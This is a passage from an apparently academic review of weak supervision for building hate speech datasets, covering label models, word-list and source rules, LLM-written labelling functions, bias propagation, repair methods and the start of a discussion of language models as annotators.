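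Both functions fire on a new post. Before anyone looks at the votes, the odds that it is hateful are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The slur list is three times as likely to fire on a hateful post as on another post, which raises the odds to 3 to 19. The source rule is ten times as likely to fire on a hateful post, which raises them to 30 to 19. The probability that the post is hateful is therefore 30 / (30 + 19), or 61%. This holds only if the two functions are independent once the true label is known, which is doubtful if users of the listed sources also use more slurs.

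The same calculation for 100,000 posts gives these results:

| Functions that fire | Hateful posts | Other posts | Probability that a post is hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 900 | 570 | 61% |
| Source rule only | 600 | 2,280 | 21% |
| Slur list only | 2,100 | 18,430 | 10% |
| Neither | 1,400 | 73,720 | 2% |

Every vote cast is "hateful", so a majority vote would label 24,880 posts as hateful, 14% of them correctly. The label model would rate 1,470 posts as more likely hateful than not, 61% of them correctly. It would also give low scores to most of the hateful posts, including the bus reply if neither function fires on it.

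The base rate has a large effect on the answer. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that half of all posts are hateful, and the post on which both functions fire would then get odds of 30 to 1, or a probability of 97%. Ratner and colleagues' formula has no term for the base rate, so anyone who uses it for hate speech should add one.

In this example the firing rates are given. A team with only these two functions could not work them out from the votes, because there are five unknowns (the base rate and two rates per function) and only three independent observed frequencies. A third independent function would give seven unknowns and seven frequencies, which is just enough. Otherwise the team needs some posts with known labels.

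### Training the end model

The label model's probabilities become training data for the end model, the classifier that the team will actually use. Snorkel trains it with a noise-aware loss, which averages the penalty for a wrong prediction over both possible labels. For the post above, the loss is

0.61 × (loss if the post is hateful) + 0.39 × (loss if it is not)

If a post's label gives it a 61% probability of being hateful, a classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss has the lowest possible loss, about 0.7, when it also predicts 61%. If it predicts 95%, its loss is about 1.2. The classifier therefore learns less from doubtful labels than from near-certain ones. Soft labels made from annotators' votes have the same effect.

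The end model takes the post's text as input instead of the votes, so it can label posts on which every function abstained. It may learn, for instance, that certain phrases often appear alongside slurs and then recognise those phrases in a post without slurs. In the example, 1,400 hateful posts can only be found this way.

Ratner and colleagues saw this on several tasks. When they extracted chemical reactions from scientific abstracts, their label model had a recall of 21.6%, and the end model raised it to 39.2% while also improving precision. The end model did slightly worse than the label model at finding married couples in news articles, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 54.2 against 57.4, but it matched a classifier trained on hand-labelled data.

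They also tested whether people could learn to write good functions quickly. Fourteen researchers with little or no experience of Snorkel spent a day learning it, including two and a half hours writing functions for the married-couples task. Their end models had an average F1 score of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on seven hours' worth of crowd workers' labels.

None of these tasks involved hate speech. It is usually clear whether an article says that two people are married, which makes a function's accuracy easier to define. A label model estimates a single true label for each post, so for hate speech it has the same limits as Dawid and Skene's method.

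### Labels from the source of a post

Yoder, Diab and colleagues (2023), in *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language*, make the strongest case for weak supervision on a problem close to hate speech, detecting white supremacist ideology. This ideology overlaps with hate speech but also includes views that attack nobody directly, such as praise of Nazism. Annotators find it hard to identify from one short post. In an earlier dataset of tweets labelled for white supremacism, Cohen's kappa was only 0.11.

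The researchers therefore labelled posts by source. Their white supremacist texts came from forums such as Stormfront and Iron March, organisations' tweets, leaked chats, books and manifestos. They also took posts from users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, who had chosen a flag such as the Nazi or Confederate one. In all, they collected 4.3 million posts.

Much of what people write on extremist forums has nothing to do with ideology. To remove such posts, the researchers dropped every text of ten words or fewer and used a computer to sort the rest into 30 topics. One researcher read 20 posts from each topic, and the team kept the six topics with the most ideological content. After sampling the forum posts, they had 118,842 texts.

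The texts labelled "not white supremacist" include 159,019 neutral texts from similar places, such as political discussion groups on Reddit and news articles, and 87,807 anti-racist texts from activist organisations, blogs and discussion groups. Each post had only one label, from its source, so no label model was needed.

Yoder and colleagues tested the classifiers on three datasets in which people had labelled individual posts from the same kinds of place as the training data. They also tested on quotes from offline white supremacist propaganda, a kind of text that none of the classifiers had trained on. Testing on more posts from the training sources would have been misleading, because a classifier could score well just by telling 4chan from Reddit. Scores are AUC multiplied by 100.

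| Training data | Average on the three datasets | Offline propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| All hand-labelled posts | 81.4 | 68.5 |
| Weakly labelled posts | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Both | 86.0 | 89.2 |
| Hand-labelled tweets from one earlier study | 81.6 | 89.1 |

The classifier trained on weak labels scored 1.8 points higher on the three datasets than the one trained on hand labels, even though that one had trained on other posts from the same datasets. This difference is too small to mean much, because each score comes from a single training run and one test set contained only about 50 white supremacist tweets. Combining both kinds of data gave a more convincing gain of 4.6 points over hand labels alone.

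On offline propaganda, weak labels beat the pooled hand labels by nearly 17 points. This gap is partly due to an unusually poor baseline, since a classifier trained on hand-labelled tweets from just one study did as well as the best combination (last row of the table). The pooled hand labels may have done so badly because they mix that study's broad definition of white supremacism with two narrower ones. The results support adding weak labels to hand labels more than replacing hand labels with them.

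White supremacist texts mention minorities much more often than news articles do, so the classifier could learn to treat any mention of a minority as a warning sign. The same can happen when builders collect posts by searching for "immigrant". The anti-racist texts were included to prevent this, because they also mention minorities often, but positively.

To measure the effect, the researchers used 762 sentences from HateCheck, a set of synthetic test sentences that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. The chosen sentences mention marginalised groups without hate, and include neutral and positive statements, reclaimed slurs, and replies that quote hate speech to reject it. A classifier trained with only neutral texts as counterexamples got 60.5% of these right and wrongly flagged about 301 as hateful. With anti-racist texts included, and a similar total number of counterexamples, it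 got 69.2% right and wrongly flagged about 235.

Choosing better counterexamples reduced the bias, but the classifier still flagged nearly a third of the harmless sentences. Its average AUC on the other four test sets also fell slightly, from 84.3 to 82.8.

### Labels from class names

A source rule needs a suitable source, and a lexicon match needs a good word list. Some methods start with a short list and extend it. One 2017 system started with hand-picked slurs, labelled posts that contained them, and then trained a slur finder and a classifier on each other's output.

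Jin, Wanner and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets*, go further and use only the names of the classes, such as "sexist" and "racist". Their method works as follows:

1. Represent each class name as a vector, using the contexts in which the word appears in the unlabelled posts.
2. Add the words with the most similar vectors to each class, giving later additions less weight.
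3. Represent each post as a vector that emphasises the words closest to any class, and group the posts into clusters around the classes.
4. Train a classifier on the half of the posts in each cluster that were assigned with the most confidence.

Jin and colleagues added a check to the last step, keeping a post only if its cluster was also the class with the most similar vector.

The method classified 96.6% of test posts correctly on Waseem and Hovy's dataset of racist and sexist tweets, compared with 98.2% for a classifier trained on thousands of hand labels. On SBIC, a larger collection of posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, it sorted posts into six target groups with 81.4% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for a classifier trained on hand labels.

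The task was much easier than detecting hate speech, because every post was known to be hateful and the method only had to find the target. The tweets also suited the method unusually well, since about 22% of the training tweets contain the word "sexist".

When the method learned the SBIC classes from Waseem and Hovy's tweets instead, accuracy fell to 69.8%. It failed on posts about Asian people and LGBT people. The word "Asian" appears only four times in those tweets, always before "women" or "girls", so the method had almost no data from which to learn that class. Jin and colleagues find this especially worrying because the groups with the least data are often minorities.

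They also tried to separate the effect of a dataset's definitions from that of its posts, which relabelling studies struggle to do. They treated the words attached to each class as its definition. Keeping the tweets but taking the class words from SBIC raised accuracy from 69.8% to 75.1%, and using SBIC's posts as well raised it to 81.4%. They conclude that definitions and data each explain part of the drop in performance between datasets. But the evidence for definitions is shaky, because macro F1, which counts small classes as much as large ones, barely changed when only the class words were replaced (58.3 to 57.8).

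### Labels from other classifiers

*SOLID* (Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues, 2020) used existing classifiers to build a dataset of more than nine million English tweets. It covers offensive language in general, and its three levels of labels record whether a tweet is offensive, whether an offensive tweet has a target, and whether that target is an individual, a group or something else. The class closest to hate speech, attacks on a group because of its identity, has 22,176 tweets.

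SOLID scores new tweets with four models trained on about 14,000 hand-labelled tweets from an earlier dataset, OLID. The models range from a simple score based on word frequencies to BERT, a pretrained language model. SOLID collects the new tweets by searching for very common words such as "the", to avoid the bias of a keyword search. For each tweet, it records the average of the four scores and how much they varied, so users can leave out tweets on which the models disagreed.

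Rosenthal and colleagues then trained BERT with and without the new data and tested it on OLID's hand-labelled test tweets. The scores are macro F1:

| Question | OLID only | OLID and SOLID |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet offensive? | 81.6 | 80.9 |
| Does it have a target? | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| What kind of target? | 58.9 | 64.3 |

The extra data helped with the second and third questions, for which OLID has few examples, but not with the first, for which it has thousands. Only 27 of OLID's test tweets are offensive without a target, so these scores are rough, but the gains also appeared on a larger test set. For the first two questions, BERT trained on only 20,000 of the nine million tweets, and adding more made no difference.

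People checked some of the models' labels. The models were wrong on 193 of the 2,380 tweets (8%) that they labelled offensive with high confidence, and on 165 of the 835 (20%) that they labelled offensive with less confidence. Of the 278 tweets that they labelled harmless with little confidence, 145 were offensive.

Much of the models' success came from swear words. On the tweets that were easy for the models, a list of 22 curse words scored 93.6, close to BERT's 98.3. On the hard tweets, which were more often offensive because of an implied insult or a negative stereotype, the list scored 58.0 and BERT 57.0. The models had learned from OLID, whose builders collected tweets by keyword, and then applied what they learned to label nine million tweets.

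### Rules written by language models

Writing good labelling functions takes time and programming skill, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. In experiments first presented in 2023, *ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The Codex functions voted on far more texts than human-written ones but were usually less accurate. For detecting spam in YouTube comments, for example, the average human-written function voted on 17% of comments with 83% accuracy, and the average Codex function on 59% with 65% accuracy. The Codex functions' accuracy rose to 80% when the prompt included a few human rules of thumb.

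One labelling function written by Codex marked a comment as spam if it contained "subscribe", "like", "share", "comment" or "watch", and marked all other comments as not spam, although the prompt included instructions for abstaining.

Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, found similar mistakes in rules from a newer model. One rule marked text messages as genuine if they contained words such as "sorry", "call" or "message", but "call" and "message" are also common in spam. Their system, RuleCleaner, repairs such rules using at most 150 labelled examples. It first finds the fewest changes to the rules' votes that would give each example enough correct votes, then adds conditions to the rules to produce those votes. For instance, one rule treated any product review containing "star" as positive, and RuleCleaner changed it to treat reviews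 that also contain "one" as negative.

RuleCleaner improved the labels from model-written rules on eight of nine datasets. A similar repair could make a slur-list rule abstain when the post also contains "called me", but only if the labelled examples included a post by someone reporting abuse.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to label the texts directly. It was the most accurate method on six of seven datasets, but it cost $254, which they consider too expensive. Cost matters less as models get cheaper. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the combined labels of several language models can match those trained on human labels. Rules still have the advantage that a person can read them to see why a post received its label.

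Lam and colleagues combine model-written keyword rules with small classifiers, some based on word counts and others on vectors that represent meaning. The classifiers learn from a hand-labelled sample, usually about 1.5% of the data. Letting them abstain when unsure improved the end model on all three datasets tested, most of all on YouTube spam, where its F1 score rose from 78.2 to 87.0. Adding functions helped only up to a point. On a dataset of voice assistant requests, labels were best with 20 functions of each kind and worse with 40.

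The method outscored a classifier trained only on the hand-labelled sample on ten of 11 datasets and tied with it on the other. It led by more than five points on only two datasets, both with fewer than 90 labelled examples. A team that can get a few hundred good labels may therefore gain little from using the method.

None of the 11 datasets contains hate speech, but one example from restaurant and shop reviews is relevant. A customer wrote that a business had closed to the public while its website and storefront still listed opening hours. The review is clearly negative but contains no negative keyword. The rules that two earlier systems had generated with language models all abstained, but Lam and colleagues' small classifiers labelled it correctly. The hostility in the bus reply is similarly indirect, so a classifier of this kind might catch it where a word list would not. It could do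 so only if the hand-labelled sample contained enough coded insults and the labellers had recognised them as insults.

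## How do labelling functions spread errors into a dataset?

A labelling function makes the same mistake on every post that fits its rule, and it may run on millions of posts, whereas a tired annotator mislabels a few posts without a pattern. The label model can correct some of the function's mistakes, but only if other functions vote on the same posts and make mistakes on different ones. The remaining mistakes end up in the end model's training data, and sometimes in its test data.

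### Word lists that are mostly wrong

Hatebase is a lexicon of words and phrases that internet users have identified as hate speech. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, searched Twitter for its terms and found tweets by 33,458 users. They collected 85.4 million tweets from those users and randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained a term from the lexicon. At least three crowd workers labelled each one as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers told them that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

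A majority of workers chose "hate speech" for only 5% of the tweets, and all of them chose it for 1.3%. They considered 76% offensive but not hate speech, and 16.6% neither. Some of the harmless tweets were in the sample only because the lexicon includes "bird" and "charlie", which people seldom use hatefully.

Used as a labelling function, this lexicon would label every tweet in the sample "hateful" and be wrong about 19 times out of 20. Most of the wrongly labelled tweets would be swearing or slang, so a classifier trained on the sample would mainly learn to detect those.

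The 5% precision is partly due to a strict definition of hate speech. Davidson and colleagues mention a comparable Twitter study that flagged 11.6% of tweets, and their own workers tended to label sexist words as offensive rather than hateful. But even at 15% precision, most of the labels would be wrong.

The same lexicon is still useful for finding posts to label by hand. Tonneau and colleagues labelled a random sample of English tweets from 2022 and found that about 0.2% were hateful, so the lexicon's 5% is roughly 25 times that rate. The two studies differ in year and definition, but the gap is large enough to explain why dataset builders keep using word lists to search.

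Davidson and colleagues recommend a small, precise lexicon over a large one that catches more, and they published a shortened version of Hatebase. Some words are easy to remove. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) had three native speakers rate the words in a different lexicon, which had 551 abusive entries. The raters disagreed with its classification of 269 words, including "aloof" and "gossip", and the researchers kept only 151 words as abusive.

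Davidson and colleagues found that some slurs appear both in hate speech and in friendly conversation or quoted rap lyrics. A labelling function with such a slur on its word list will mislabel the conversations and lyrics as hate speech, but it will miss some of the attacks if the slur is removed.

### Counting the same evidence several times

In the previous section's example, a match on the slur list tripled the odds that a post was hateful, from 1:19 to 3:19. With no other labelling functions, that is a probability of 14%.

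Now suppose that five people on the team each write a slur list, and all of them copy most of their words from the same website. A post with a common slur sets off all five. A label model that treats the lists as independent multiplies the odds by three each time:

| Lists that fire | Odds that the post is hateful | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% |
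| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| 5 | 243 to 19 | 93% |

The four extra lists contain no new information, so only about 14 in 100 of these posts are hateful, whatever the label model calculates. Training on probabilities normally protects the end model from doubtful labels, but it doesn't help here because the labels don't look doubtful.

Snorkel's designers describe an extreme case with ten labelling functions. Five are identical and right half the time, while the other five make independent errors and are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent concludes that the five copies are always right and the five good functions are right half the time. This happens because the model estimates accuracy from how often functions agree, and the copies always agree with each other. It then takes the copies' answers as the true labels, although half of them are wrong, and the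 good functions match those answers only half the time.

Snorkel's model includes weights for pairs of functions that vote alike, which are meant to prevent this, and Snorkel can search for such pairs using only the votes. The user chooses how strong the link between two functions must be before the model includes it. If the threshold is too high, the model misses real copies, and if it is too low, the model becomes slow and starts to fit chance patterns.

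Labelling functions for hate speech can rely on the same signal even when they look different. A team might combine a slur list with a toxicity classifier, assuming that they provide two kinds of evidence. If the classifier was trained on tweets collected by searching for slurs, both may be reacting to the same words. Both would then mislabel a tweet in which a woman repeats a slur to report abuse she received, and the label model would count their agreement as confirmation.

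### Functions that are less accurate for some groups

Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*, studied what happens when a function is less accurate for posts about one group. One of their datasets was CivilComments, a large collection of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The researchers wrote seven labelling functions for it, each using a list of words about one subject: sex, LGBTQ people, religion, race, swearing, threats or insults. A function voted "toxic" if a comment contained a word from its list and "not toxic" otherwise, with no option to abstain.

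The race list includes "racist" and "supremacist", but also "black", "white", "african" and "chinese". The labelling function that uses it therefore votes "toxic" on nearly every comment that refers to Black people, whatever the comment says about them.

One of the study's two measures of unfairness is the equal-opportunity gap, which is a difference in recall between groups. Here the groups are comments that mention Black people and comments that do not:

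gap = | P(flagged, given toxic and mentions Black people) − P(flagged, given toxic and does not) |

A gap of 0 means that the classifier catches the same share of toxic comments in both groups. The other measure, the demographic parity gap, is the difference in the share of all comments that the classifier flags, toxic or not. Shin and colleagues trained the same simple classifier on different labels, with these results:

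| Training labels | F1 | Equal-opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.251 | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| Word lists | 0.223 | 0.546 | 0.560 |
| Word lists after repair (three versions) | 0.047 to 0.070 | 0.026 to 0.047 | 0.028 to 0.048 |

The first two classifiers have similar F1 scores, but the gap is six times as large with the word lists. Comparing only F1 scores would therefore make the lists look like a good cheap substitute for human labels. Nearly all of the gap seems to come from the race list, which has a gap of 0.574 on its own. No other list has a gap above 0.054.

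The classifier was not unusually good at protecting Black people, although the equal-opportunity gap could suggest this on its own because it covers only toxic comments. People had labelled 31.5% of the comments mentioning Black people as toxic, compared with 10.6% of the others, a difference of 21 points, but the classifier flagged the two groups at rates 56 points apart. If the test comments had about the same rates of toxicity, the classifier must also have flagged at least 40% of the harmless comments that mention Black people.

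Shin and colleagues assume that a function is most accurate on texts like the ones its author had in mind, and that its accuracy falls towards coin-tossing as texts get less similar to these. They prove that under this assumption weak labels can be arbitrarily unfair even when the true labels are fair. Their repair tries to undo the shift, one function at a time:

1. Estimate the function's accuracy in each group from how often it agrees with the other functions.
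2. If it is clearly less accurate in one group, represent each text as a vector and find the mapping that moves that group's texts onto the other group's with the least total movement. This is called optimal transport.
3. For each moved text, find the nearest text in the other group and copy the function's vote on that text.

Ideally, a comment about a Black politician's budget would then get the vote that the race list gave a similar comment about another politician's budget. One of the three versions skips the transport and copies the vote on the nearest text in the other group.

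The repair nearly closed the gap on CivilComments, but F1 fell from 0.223 to between 0.047 and 0.070. Unless the repaired classifiers' flags were worse than random, an F1 that low means they caught only about 2% to 5% of the toxic comments. A classifier that flags nothing has no gap, so these small gaps are poor evidence of fairness. Accuracy rose slightly, from 85.4% to about 88%, but only because the classifiers now called nearly everything harmless, as most comments are. Shin and colleagues blame the imbalance, since only about a tenth of the comments are toxic. Hate speech is rarer still on ordinary social media.

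The method also has a problem specific to hate speech. It replaces a function's vote on a comment about one group with the function's vote on a similar comment about someone else, even though whether a comment is hate speech depends partly on whom it is about.

### Errors inherited from earlier labels

Shin and colleagues also tested the seven word lists on HateXplain, counting both hateful and offensive posts as toxic. Each list labelled only 40.5% to 45.1% of posts correctly, worse than tossing a coin. Most posts there count as toxic, and the lists mislabelled most of those because they mark a post "not toxic" whenever it contains none of their words.

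To get usable labels, the researchers added five classifiers from Detoxify, an open-source project that trains models on comments labelled by people. The classifiers were right on 62.5% to 64.9% of posts. The weak supervision therefore still depended on human annotators, who had labelled other comments for another purpose, under a definition of toxicity rather than hate speech.

An existing classifier used as a labelling function passes on the errors in its own training labels. If earlier annotators marked harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, as Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests that some did, a classifier trained on their labels will do the same to any number of new posts. If the new dataset's documentation names only the classifier, users have to trace the classifier's training data to find out whose judgement the labels reflect.

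Using several such classifiers doesn't necessarily help. The five Detoxify models come from one project, so they probably share many errors, and a label model that treats them as independent would count those errors several times. The end model trained on labels from all 12 functions classified 58.4% of posts correctly, fewer than any of the five Detoxify models did alone. The same kind of end model reached 69.8% when trained on human labels, so its simplicity explains only part of the low accuracy.

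The repair worked better on HateXplain than on CivilComments. On HateXplain, its best version cut the equal-opportunity gap between posts about race and other posts from 0.133 to 0.037 and raised F1 from 0.590 to 0.687. HateXplain's labels are unreliable, so small differences mean little, but these are not small. The repair may need functions that are fairly accurate for at least one group, and the added classifiers were much better than the word lists.

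### Collecting, labelling and testing with the same words

A team that collects posts with a slur list and then labels them with the same list will label every post "hateful", because they all match it. In the worked example, the slur list flagged 3,000 of the 5,000 hateful posts, a recall of 60%. If the team kept only the posts that matched, the list's recall would appear to be 100%, because the other 2,000 hateful posts would be missing from the dataset. If the team also labelled its test data with the list, a classifier that had learned only the listed words would get a perfect score.

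Human labels remove only part of the problem, because the search words still determine which texts the annotators see. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, showed this with Waseem and Hovy's tweets, counting both racist and sexist tweets as abusive. Many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the ten words most strongly linked to abuse.

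The researchers trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier labelled 70% of them as abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive.

The same kind of classifier had a macro F1 of 80.5 on the dataset itself, which did not reveal the football problem. When Wiegand and colleagues removed the 17 search words that Waseem and Hovy had used to find the tweets, the score fell to 76.3. Removing 25 topic words such as "football" instead lowered it to 74.7. The score fell much further, to between 53.0 and 61.7, when they tested the classifier on five other datasets. A classifier trained on another set of tweets, collected almost at random, scored 84.7 on comments from Wikipedia.

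A few accounts wrote most of the abusive tweets in this dataset. One account posted 99% of the racist tweets, and two others posted more than 70% of the sexist ones. Wiegand and colleagues point to two research teams that added information about the tweets' authors to their classifiers and reported good results on this dataset alone. A labelling function that marked every tweet from the main racist account as racist would likewise have looked almost perfect on this dataset but been useless on any other.

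Razo and Kübler objected that Wiegand and colleagues had compared datasets from different platforms, so the effect of the sampling method could not be separated from that of the platform. They therefore used both sampling methods on the same source, drawing samples of 20,000 comments from a Wikipedia collection and from a news collection, either at random or by searching for topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". The table gives F1 scores for the abusive class.

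| Source | Random sample | Topic words |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| News comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Razo and Kübler conclude that the source matters more than the sampling method, and the 32-point difference between the two random samples supports this. But topic sampling lowered the scores by 14 and 5 points. They also tested each classifier on posts sampled the same way as its training data, so their experiment could not show whether a classifier mistakes ordinary talk about a topic for abuse.

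Searching for abusive words has a different drawback, because it finds few posts like the bus reply. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) argue in *Implicitly abusive language* that the design of existing datasets is one reason classifiers still do badly on abuse that uses no abusive words.

### Do end models correct the errors or copy them?

Ratner and colleagues found that end models can find cases on which every function abstained, so these models may also avoid some of the functions' mistakes. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) examined when this happens, using eight English datasets about topics, sentiment, names and similar tasks, but none about hate speech.

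One study trained a pretrained language model on weak labels and compared its predictions with the correct labels as training went on. Early in training, the model was already more accurate than the rules that produced the weak labels. With more training, it began to reproduce the weak labels, including their errors. Models pretrained on much less text reproduced the errors almost from the start. Extensive pretraining seems to lead a model to learn broad patterns first, and only later that one particular word always comes with one particular label.

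The team therefore has to stop training at the right moment, which it can't find with weak labels. Zhu and colleagues compared several training methods, including some designed to withstand noisy labels. When they chose each model's settings using a weakly labelled validation set, the models barely beat the weak labels, and settings picked at random worked just as well. Every method needed correctly labelled examples to do clearly better.

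A team that has labelled examples could also train on them directly. Training on ten examples per class beat one of the best weak supervision methods on most of the text classification tasks. With 50 per class, adding the weak labels improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reply that those datasets were too easy. They measured how many hand-labelled examples a classifier needs to do as well without weak labels as with them. On four of six older datasets, it needed fewer than 200. On two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and product reviews into 31, it needed more than 1,000.

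Of the researchers' datasets, the one of unfair terms in online contracts is the most like hate speech data, because over 90% of its sentences belong to one class and judging the rest takes expertise. A classifier trained only on the 200 available hand-labelled sentences never performed as well as one trained with weak labels. The weak labels still took human work, as a law graduate student wrote the labelling functions after studying 24 labelled examples, and the researchers studied 250 for another dataset.

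Hate speech detection has few classes, like the easy tasks, but its rare class is hard to judge, like the contracts. At the average base rate of 0.29%, a team that insists on a random sample would have to read about 3,400 posts to find even ten hateful ones. Annotators also disagree about many hateful posts, so the "correct" labels that both studies rely on are harder to get.

Labelling online propaganda poses a similar difficulty, and weak labels did very badly at it. *HQP* (Maarouf, Bär and colleagues, 2023) compares paid annotators' labels for 30,000 English posts about Russia's war against Ukraine with weak labels from a simple rule, which looks for posts that other users have accused of being propaganda. The two sets of labels agreed on only 41% of posts.

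The researchers then trained classifiers on each set and tested them on human labels. The best classifier trained on the rule's labels had an AUC of 56.8, barely better than guessing, compared with 92.3 for the best one trained on human labels. About 16% of the posts flagged by the rule-trained classifiers were propaganda, compared with 15% of all posts. Training on just 64 hand-labelled examples worked better than training on the rule's labels.

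The end models could not correct the rule's errors, presumably because there were too many and they followed a pattern. Users accuse many posts about the war of being propaganda, and a classifier can learn which posts attract the accusation. Yoder and colleagues' source labels for white supremacist texts worked much better, but the team had first filtered out short posts and off-topic material, so the labels were probably right far more often.

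The word lists on CivilComments had the same kind of fault. A rule that labels every comment containing "black" as toxic creates a simple, consistent pattern, and the end model, which was also simple, learned it. A large pretrained language model might have learned the pattern somewhat less if training had stopped early, but choosing when to stop would have required hand-labelled comments.

### Finding and repairing faulty functions

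The easiest check is to read a random sample of the posts each function flags. A team that believed Hatebase was 60% precise would expect about 30 hateful posts in a sample of 50, but would find only two or three if its precision were 5%. Fifty posts are too few to distinguish 55% precision from 65%, but enough to reveal a precision as low as 5%. A race list like the one on CivilComments needs a separate sample of posts about each group, because its overall accuracy of 84.7% looks unremarkable.

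Missed posts take more reading to find. In the worked example, about 2% of the posts on which neither function fired were hateful, so an annotator who read 500 of them would find about nine hateful posts. A team can also check how often each pair of functions agrees. If two functions agree far more often than their accuracies would explain, they are probably using the same evidence, and the team can merge them or keep one.

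The test data should be hand-labelled posts selected without the labelling functions. When a random sample would contain too little abuse, Wiegand and colleagues recommend testing on a dataset built by other people, since its biases are likely to differ. They also suggest adding random posts that contain words the search has skewed, such as "football", and limiting the number of posts from each author. They warn that this would not fully fix Waseem and Hovy's data, which contains other skewed words. Yoder and colleagues' anti-racist counterexamples use the same idea.

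Improving the labelling functions can help more than improving the label model that combines their votes. For a dataset about chemicals and proteins, Zhang and colleagues rewrote existing functions with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, changing some keywords and taking into account how far apart the chemical and protein names were in the text. The combined labels' precision rose from 55% to 63%, while the share of texts they covered fell from 86% to 81%. A classifier trained without weak labels then needed about 1,600 hand-labelled examples to match one trained with them, up from 800. When they compared ways to combine votes, a simple majority did as well as more elaborate label models. That may not hold for functions that can only vote "hateful" or abstain, for which majority vote did badly in the worked example.

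Hand labels help most when they include many posts that the functions got wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained models on weak labels first and then on a few correct ones, and varied how often the two agreed. The models performed best when about half of the correct labels contradicted the weak ones, and their performance dropped sharply when more than 70% matched. For a slur list, useful posts to label by hand would include those that quote or reclaim a slur, and hateful posts without one.

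Another remedy needs no hand labels. Sedova and Roth (2022), in *ULF*, apply cross-validation, the kind of check behind confident learning, to labelling functions. They divide the data by which functions fired:

1. Group the posts by the exact combination of functions that fired on them, and split these combinations into several parts.
2. Train a classifier on all parts but one, and use it to predict labels for the part left out. Repeat this for every part.
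3. Keep only the predictions that are more confident than average for their class.
4. For each function, count how often these predictions put its posts in each class.
5. Replace the function's fixed vote with a blend of the old vote and the new counts.

The last step is

T* = pQ + (1 − p)T

where T records the class that each function originally voted for, Q is the new estimate, and p, between 0 and 1, sets how far to trust it. In data on spam comments under YouTube videos, one function voted "spam" on any comment containing "my". That is right for a comment advertising "my channel" and wrong for one about "my daughter". The method weakened the function's link to spam. On one comment with two votes for each class, the adjusted votes came to 2.42 for spam and 1.58 against, which gave the correct label.

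Across six datasets, none of them about hate speech, the method averaged 68.4, compared with 61.4 for majority vote, 64.8 for Snorkel's label model and 66.8 for the best alternative. It had the best score on four of the six. Its scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of four set-ups for each dataset, but two of the set-ups, each used on all six datasets, still averaged more than the best alternative, with 67.6 and 67.1.

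Sedova and Roth warn that their method may work less well when most of the functions are highly unreliable, which could easily be true of a collection of hate speech word lists. The method also checks each function against a classifier trained on the others. If five slur lists share a fault, a classifier trained on four of them will probably make the same mistakes as the fifth. If only one function correctly detects a coded insult, the classifier will probably label those posts harmless, and the method will reduce that function's influence. Dawid and Skene's method does the same to an annotator who notices what colleagues miss. Before accepting the corrections, a team should read some of the posts whose labels changed.

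## Can language models replace human annotators?

A large language model can label posts that word lists and source rules miss. It works from the same written guidelines as a human annotator, often for a fraction of a cent per post.

### How a model labels a post

The team writes a prompt containing the guidelines, the post and the answer format. The model returns a label or, if prompted to, a probability for each label. People label a sample of the posts without seeing the model's answers, and the team compares the two sets of labels. Some teams then use the model's labels directly. Others train a small classifier on them, because running a large model on every new post is too slow and expensive for a big platform, as *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* notes.

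Unlike a labelling function, a model can change its answer because of details in the prompt that have nothing to do with the post. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using 12 versions of the task with the same definitions. For example, some versions presented one tweet at a time and others six, and some also required a confidence score.

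When a model repeated the same version of the labelling task, its labels hardly changed (median Fleiss' kappa 0.91). Agreement was lower between different versions (median Cohen's kappa 0.76). The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the version. The share also varied across five versions given to human annotators, but about half as much. No single correction would remove the differences between versions, because showing six tweets at once raised the share for three models and lowered it for four.

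### An experiment with TikTok comments

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested whether model labels can replace human labels for training a classifier. They collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties and kept 277,902 in German. A language model then picked out the 25,974 that discuss immigration.

The task was to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. Annotators barely agreed in a pilot with a single question (Fleiss' kappa 0.175), so the researchers split it in two. The first question is whether the comment refers to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy. If it does, the second is whether it portrays these groups negatively, for instance through stereotypes, calls for deportation or blame for social problems. A comment counts as hostile only if both answers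 are yes, as they would be for the bus reply.

Six crowd workers answered these questions for 5,000 comments. One person labelled each of the 3,800 training comments, and three or six people labelled each of the 1,200 comments used for tuning and testing. Agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha 0.43 to 0.49). An expert relabelled 120 of the 1,200 without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the majority on 88% of them.

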